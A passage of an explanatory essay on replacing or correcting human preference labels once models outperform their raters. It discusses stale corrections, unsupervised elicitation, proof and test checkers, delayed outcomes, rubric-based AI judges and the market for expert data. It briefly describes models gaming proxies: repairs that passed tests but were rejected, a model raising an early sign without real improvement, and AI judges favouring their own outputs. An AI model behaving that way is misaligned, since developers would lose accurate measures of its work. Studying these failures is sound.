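Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi passages and found a gain of 13.8 points. For Turkish, the AI judge found a gain of 4.6 points, which nobody has checked with human raters. The Turkish gain could be smaller because the researchers left the Turkish data unfiltered, whereas they had filtered the Hindi data to keep corrections of style and punctuation, or because the newer model was already better at Turkish.

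Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three changes are necessary, but the first two together achieved half of the Hindi gain. They also did not test every combination and trained each method only once.

The loss of accuracy shows the risk of learning from stale data. The editors had simplified formal wording, and the model learned to simplify where it shouldn't. The translators found a smaller loss of 3.5 points, mostly from short passages that the model left untranslated. A company might accept this in product descriptions but not in safety warnings.

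If the researchers had used the old corrections as their test, they would have rejected StalePO. Copying the corrections raised the score on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference text, from 37.4 to 45.8, while StalePO lowered it to 36.4. If a newer model is better than the corrections in every respect, it can't learn anything more from them.

### Training without the raters' labels

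If a model judges better than its raters, a developer may do better to leave their labels out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model produce its own labels by looking for a set that fits together. The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. The program picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others. It then fixes any contradictions, such as two labels that each call a different answer the better one. The program keeps the change if it raises this score:

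score = weight × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − number of contradictions

The program sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. It can also revise labels it gave earlier. The finished set should reflect a single concept the model has already learned, such as helpfulness.

In one task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people were right about 60% of the time on a sample of the test pairs. The method used no human labels and was right about 80% of the time, about as often as a model trained on the true answers. On preferences between chat answers, it agreed with the majority of four raters 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on ordinary human labels.

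The researchers also trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a reward model built from such labels. On average it scored as well as a version trained with Anthropic's own human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they do not show that users would like the two versions equally.

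The method fails when the developer wants something the model has no reason to expect. In one test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. The bicycle company could use it to learn which instructions are clearer, but not to learn that its managers want every brake repair to end with a trip to a shop. People still have to state such preferences and check that the labels reflect what they meant.

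### Mistakes that the model learns from its raters

None of these methods reliably corrects a mistake that most raters share. Burns and colleagues showed this by giving strong models sets of labels with the same number of mistakes but different patterns. The models became much more accurate than their labels when the mistakes were random, but hardly improved on them when the mistakes followed a pattern the models could easily reproduce.

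Human mistakes may be especially easy for language models to reproduce. The models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they may predict a person's mistakes better than a small model's. Burns and colleagues found that larger models copied fewer of the mistakes made by their small-model supervisors, but this may not hold for human supervisors. Leaving out the raters' labels doesn't solve the problem, because the model may have learned the same misconceptions from its training text.

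A developer can check whether a reward model has copied its raters' mistakes by testing both on pairs with known answers. Suppose the bicycle company's raters get 80 of 200 workshop-tested pairs wrong, and a reward model trained on their other labels gets 60 wrong. If the mistakes were unrelated, about 24 of the 60 would be on pairs the raters also got wrong. Some extra overlap is normal, because certain pairs are hard for everyone. But if the overlap is 55, the reward model has probably learned the raters' habits.

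The same pairs can show when to stop training. On OpenAI's preference data, when the strong model was far ahead of its supervisor, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 5 points, but finding the peak required true labels. The bicycle company could use some of its workshop-tested pairs to decide when to stop, and keep the rest to measure the finished model.

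## Deciding what should replace human preferences, and where nothing should

Every method of learning from raters whom the model has overtaken needs some trusted answers to check the result against. A developer that can get trusted answers in bulk may not need the raters' verdicts at all. Developers choosing a replacement should therefore start by working out what can provide trusted answers for the task.

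| What can settle which output is better | What to use | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the output | The checker's result | Decide what it should check |
| Later events show which output was better | Outcomes, plus a faster judge calibrated on them | Record the results and watch for harm in the meantime |
| Experts can state what makes an output good, but can't judge every case | A written rubric or set of principles that a model applies | Write the standards and check a sample of the verdicts |
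| Nothing except what the people affected want | Those people's own choices | Choose |

For questions of fact or skill, a developer should use the highest row that applies. Questions about what people want belong in the last row, however good the model is.

### Tests and proofs that a computer can check

Training on a checker needs no reward model. The model writes several answers to one problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. In a common method that Yang and colleagues describe, the developer then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

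advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 2 of 8 programs pass their tests, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two that passed get an advantage of +1.7 and the others get −0.6, so training makes programs like the passing ones more likely and programs like the failing ones less likely. This signal does not become less accurate as the model improves, but it disappears once all 8 programs pass, and the developer then needs harder problems.

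In mathematics, a proof checker can far outdo expert readers. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code.

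The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces it to a 1986 paper by John Walter, who had claimed that a certain operation never leads out of a particular family of groups. The agents found a counterexample. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original proof. Mathematicians then used a theory of Solomon's to devise a different route, and the agents completed it by proving a new theorem.

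The classification still held, but the flawed argument had been in print for 40 years. A rater asked to compare that argument with a sound one would have had little chance of picking correctly, and a panel of experts might well have agreed on the wrong answer.

A checker verifies only the statement it receives. Suppose someone translating a theorem into Lean adds a condition that no group can meet. The theorem then holds trivially because it applies to no groups, and Lean will accept a worthless proof. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) lists faithfulness to the source text among the four main technical difficulties of a separate project, led from Tsinghua University, to formalise the same classification. It reports that the project's system stops and hands doubtful cases to people. In a later project, *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, Axiom linked each formal statement to the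 passage it is meant to express, which helps, but someone still has to compare the two.

Program tests have the same weakness. The open-source maintainers rejected about half of the repairs that had passed them. A developer that replaces raters with a checker should therefore spend some of the savings on reviewing what the checker checks.

### Outcomes that arrive later

The bicycle company's workshop can soon tell whether a repair works, but it may take six months to learn whether the repair lasts. If the company releases a new model every three months, each six-month result applies to instructions from two versions ago.

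Waiting also harms some customers. If 1,000 people a month follow the instructions, and a fault in them ruins 3% of the repairs, about 180 people will have made a bad repair before the first six-month result comes in. Delay also makes causes harder to trace. A brake may fail because the instructions were wrong or because the rider skipped a step. Yang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in training models on long tasks, where a late result depends on many earlier decisions.

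A practical compromise is to train the model on a faster judge's estimates and use outcomes to calibrate them. Each time the company issues instructions, it records the judge's estimate of the chance that the repair will last. Six months later, it groups the repairs by estimate. If only 75% of the repairs the judge had put at 90% lasted, the company should read future estimates of 90% as 75%.

This corrects overconfidence but doesn't change how the judge ranks any two repairs, as long as higher estimates still mean better odds. To improve the ranking, the company has to retrain the judge on the outcomes. Both steps assume the judge will make the same kinds of mistakes on the new model's instructions as on the old model's, which becomes less likely the more the model changes.

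An early sign, such as brake pad wear after a month, can shorten the wait if it predicted which past repairs lasted. The company should still keep collecting six-month results, because a model trained on the early sign may learn to improve that sign without making repairs last longer.

### Rubrics and AI feedback

For most professional work, neither a program nor a single event can show whether the result is good. Experts may still be able to describe good work in a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, like those physicians wrote for HealthBench. A model scores each answer against the rubric, and the total becomes the answer's reward.

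If the experts cannot write criteria for each task, they can write general principles, such as "prefer the answer that is safer for a beginner". In this method, called AI feedback, a model uses these principles to choose between two answers, and the developer trains on its choice as it would on a rater's. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how developers adopted models' verdicts for reward modelling, filtering machine-written training data and other training after the verdicts proved close enough to human judgement on many open-ended tasks.

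AI feedback carries the faults of the model that gives it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) collects evidence that AI judges rate their own outputs more favourably than other models', prefer long answers and answers with lists regardless of quality, and are swayed by the order of the options. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems either treat AI judges' verdicts as the truth or try to correct them with rules of thumb.

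Giving an AI judge a rubric does not necessarily help. Researchers at Meta removed a section from published computer-science papers and had AI judges compare the expert's original with a machine-written replacement. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that the judges preferred the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a standard rubric, a judge scored the machine's version higher every time. A rubric that rewards what is easy to list, such as a clear statement of the contribution, may miss what makes expert writing better, though the experts' versions may not all have been better. Meta claims to have solved the problem by using graders that favour expert writing, but that claim is based on 38 human judgements, 18 of them from authors rating sections of their own papers.

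The trusted labels can also be machine-made. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges on 54 collections of code, but human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated on those scores had labelled the other 39. The paper calls this a real weakness because most of its agreement figures compare one model with another from the same family.

Experts are still the best judges available for some work. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess models on open-ended tasks. It also acknowledges that adding newer models becomes less feasible as the organisation loses access to the original experts. The test included only one AI judge, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI judges in general.

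### How many trusted labels a model judge can save

A developer can use a few trusted labels to correct a large number of AI verdicts. Suppose an AI judge passes or fails every set of repair instructions that the company's model writes, and the workshop tests some of them. For every 100 sets:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the workshop | 68 | 12 |
| Doesn't work | 8 | 12 |

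The model succeeds 80% of the time, and the judge is also right 80% of the time. But the judge passes only 76 sets, which makes the model look 4 points worse than it is. The simplest correction is:

corrected rate = judge's pass rate on all sets + average of (workshop result − judge's verdict) on tested sets

This gives a corrected rate of 76% + 4 points, or 80%. The corrected rate is right on average, but the judge makes so many mistakes in both directions that it is noisier than the workshop results alone. The company would do better to ignore this judge than to use it this way.

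A weighted average of the corrected rate and the plain workshop rate fixes the problem. With the best weights, and with unlimited AI verdicts:

trusted labels needed with the judge / trusted labels needed without it = 1 − ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the example, ρ² is 0.18, so the company needs 82 workshop tests instead of 100.

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges. In that case, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many AI verdicts the developer collects.

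To see why, suppose a better model produces 100 sets, 90 of which work, and the judge assesses 90 of the 100 correctly. A judge that passed every set would also be right about 90, but it would be useless. At best, a judge that makes 10 mistakes would catch all 10 faulty sets and wrongly fail 10 good ones. Half of its warnings would be false, and it would reduce the number of trusted labels needed by about 44%.

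The limit is less strict when judging an answer is easier than producing one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of the labels. But in Dorner and colleagues' experiments on multiple-choice questions and chat answers, savings exceeded half only when the judge was stronger than the model it judged, and they were often much smaller. The models in those experiments are from 2024 or earlier, but the proof does not depend on which models a developer uses.

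Without correction, a judge can even rank better models lower. Suppose a judge gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and two better models get all of those and some others right. If the developer treats the judge's answers as the truth, the model with 90% accuracy will score 90%, but the one with 95% accuracy will score only 85%, because it repeats fewer of the judge's mistakes. Random mistakes do much less harm. In another of Dorner and colleagues' experiments, a judge that was right only 60% of the time, with random errors, ranked the models in almost exactly the right order.

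The developer therefore still needs a sample of trusted labels. To measure a success rate near 80% to within 3 points, the bicycle company would need about 680 workshop tests without a judge, or about 560 with the judge in the example. With any judge no more accurate than the model, it would need at least 340. It also needs a new sample for each version, as it does when it tests raters.

These labels have to come from a source more reliable than the judge. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to crowd workers, so if a majority of crowd workers is less accurate than the model, their labels can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. Using labels from overtaken raters to correct the judge would shift its results towards the raters' own mistakes.

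The proof is about measuring a model and doesn't limit how one can be trained. AI feedback might train a model well with very few human labels, but the developer would need the trusted sample to check whether it had worked.

### Where people's preferences are the answer

A customer writes that her bicycle's disc brakes squeal and asks how to oil them. She wants quiet brakes and believes oil is a safe way to get them. That belief is false, because oil on a brake disc soaks into the pads and the bicycle may not stop. A mechanic or a model can correct it. But she should decide whether quiet brakes are worth the price of new pads, and making the model more capable will not make it a better authority on that.

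An ordinary preference label mixes the two. If she compares instructions for oiling the brakes with instructions for replacing the pads, she may choose the oil because of her mistake about what it does. A developer can separate her wishes from her beliefs by treating the value of a set of instructions as a sum over the possible results:

value = sum of (chance of each result × how much the customer values that result)

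Suppose she values quiet, working brakes at 10, squealing but working brakes at 4 and brakes that fail at −100, and the cost and trouble of new pads subtract 3. She thinks oil is certain to work, so she values it at 10 and new pads at 7. If the workshop finds that oil makes the brakes fail 80% of the time, its true value is 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 10 = −78, and new pads are the best choice. But if new pads subtracted 8 instead of 3, they would be worth only 2, and she would be better off leaving the squeal alone.

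A model can become better than people at estimating how likely each result is, but the right answer also depends on how much the customer values each one. The company should therefore ask raters to choose between results, such as keeping squealing brakes at no cost or paying for new pads to make them quiet, and have the workshop or a model predict which instructions produce which result.

People can be wrong about what they will enjoy, so they are worth asking again once they have lived with a result. A model may learn to predict someone's choices very well, but if she rejects a prediction when she knows the facts, that prediction was wrong. The company should also record what customers want before the model argues for an answer, since a persuasive model could change their wishes as well as their beliefs.

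She has authority over her own trade-offs, but not over whether to ride with failing brakes among other people, because their interests count too. A paid rater cannot simply stand in for her either. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* corrects for errors that arise when the raters in a test differ from the product's future users, partly by using ratings from a model that plays the role of a particular kind of person. Simulated raters may help to adjust a sample, but they have no wishes of their own for the product to satisfy.

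### What the market for human data shows

Spending on human expertise has grown while models have been overtaking people. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, cites The Information for these figures and adds that about 91% of the money came from companies that build foundation models. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that one of the company's chief executives put its annualised revenue in June at more than $2 billion.

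Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, so these figures overstate what the company earns and are a better guide to what its customers spend. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each per day. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists much higher advertised rates of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for certain physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, so many contractors presumably work short hours or for much less.

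The work people do to train AI has also changed. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) reports that earlier workers wrote and scored chatbots' answers, which produced models that sounded clever but were not reliable enough. Software was the exception, because a computer could test the code. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work means in other fields. One writer joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Each task took hours.

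Mercor also builds tests around individual companies' standards. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which recreates business software for AI agents to practise on. Some researchers think such practice environments could replace human feedback in some areas, but Mercor says experts are still irreplaceable in fields such as law.

Rising spending shows that AI companies still expect to gain from experts' work, but the revenue figures don't separate comparisons from rubrics, tasks and tests, so they don't show whether experts' preference labels are still accurate. Falling accuracy could increase spending for a while, because a developer needs more labels when raters are less accurate and, once its model overtakes cheap raters, may have to replace them with lawyers and physicists.

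*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models grow more capable. Foody runs Mercor and so has an interest in the claim, but part of the argument fits the distinction between wishes and beliefs. An agent has to know how a particular company wants its work done, and that is partly the company's decision. A model can learn the company's rules, but people have to set them and say when they change.

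Total demand is also a poor guide to how long any one kind of data will sell. The writer's project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Someone who holds preference data would learn less from Mercor's total revenue than from what buyers now pay for unaided comparisons and how much those comparisons improve a current model.
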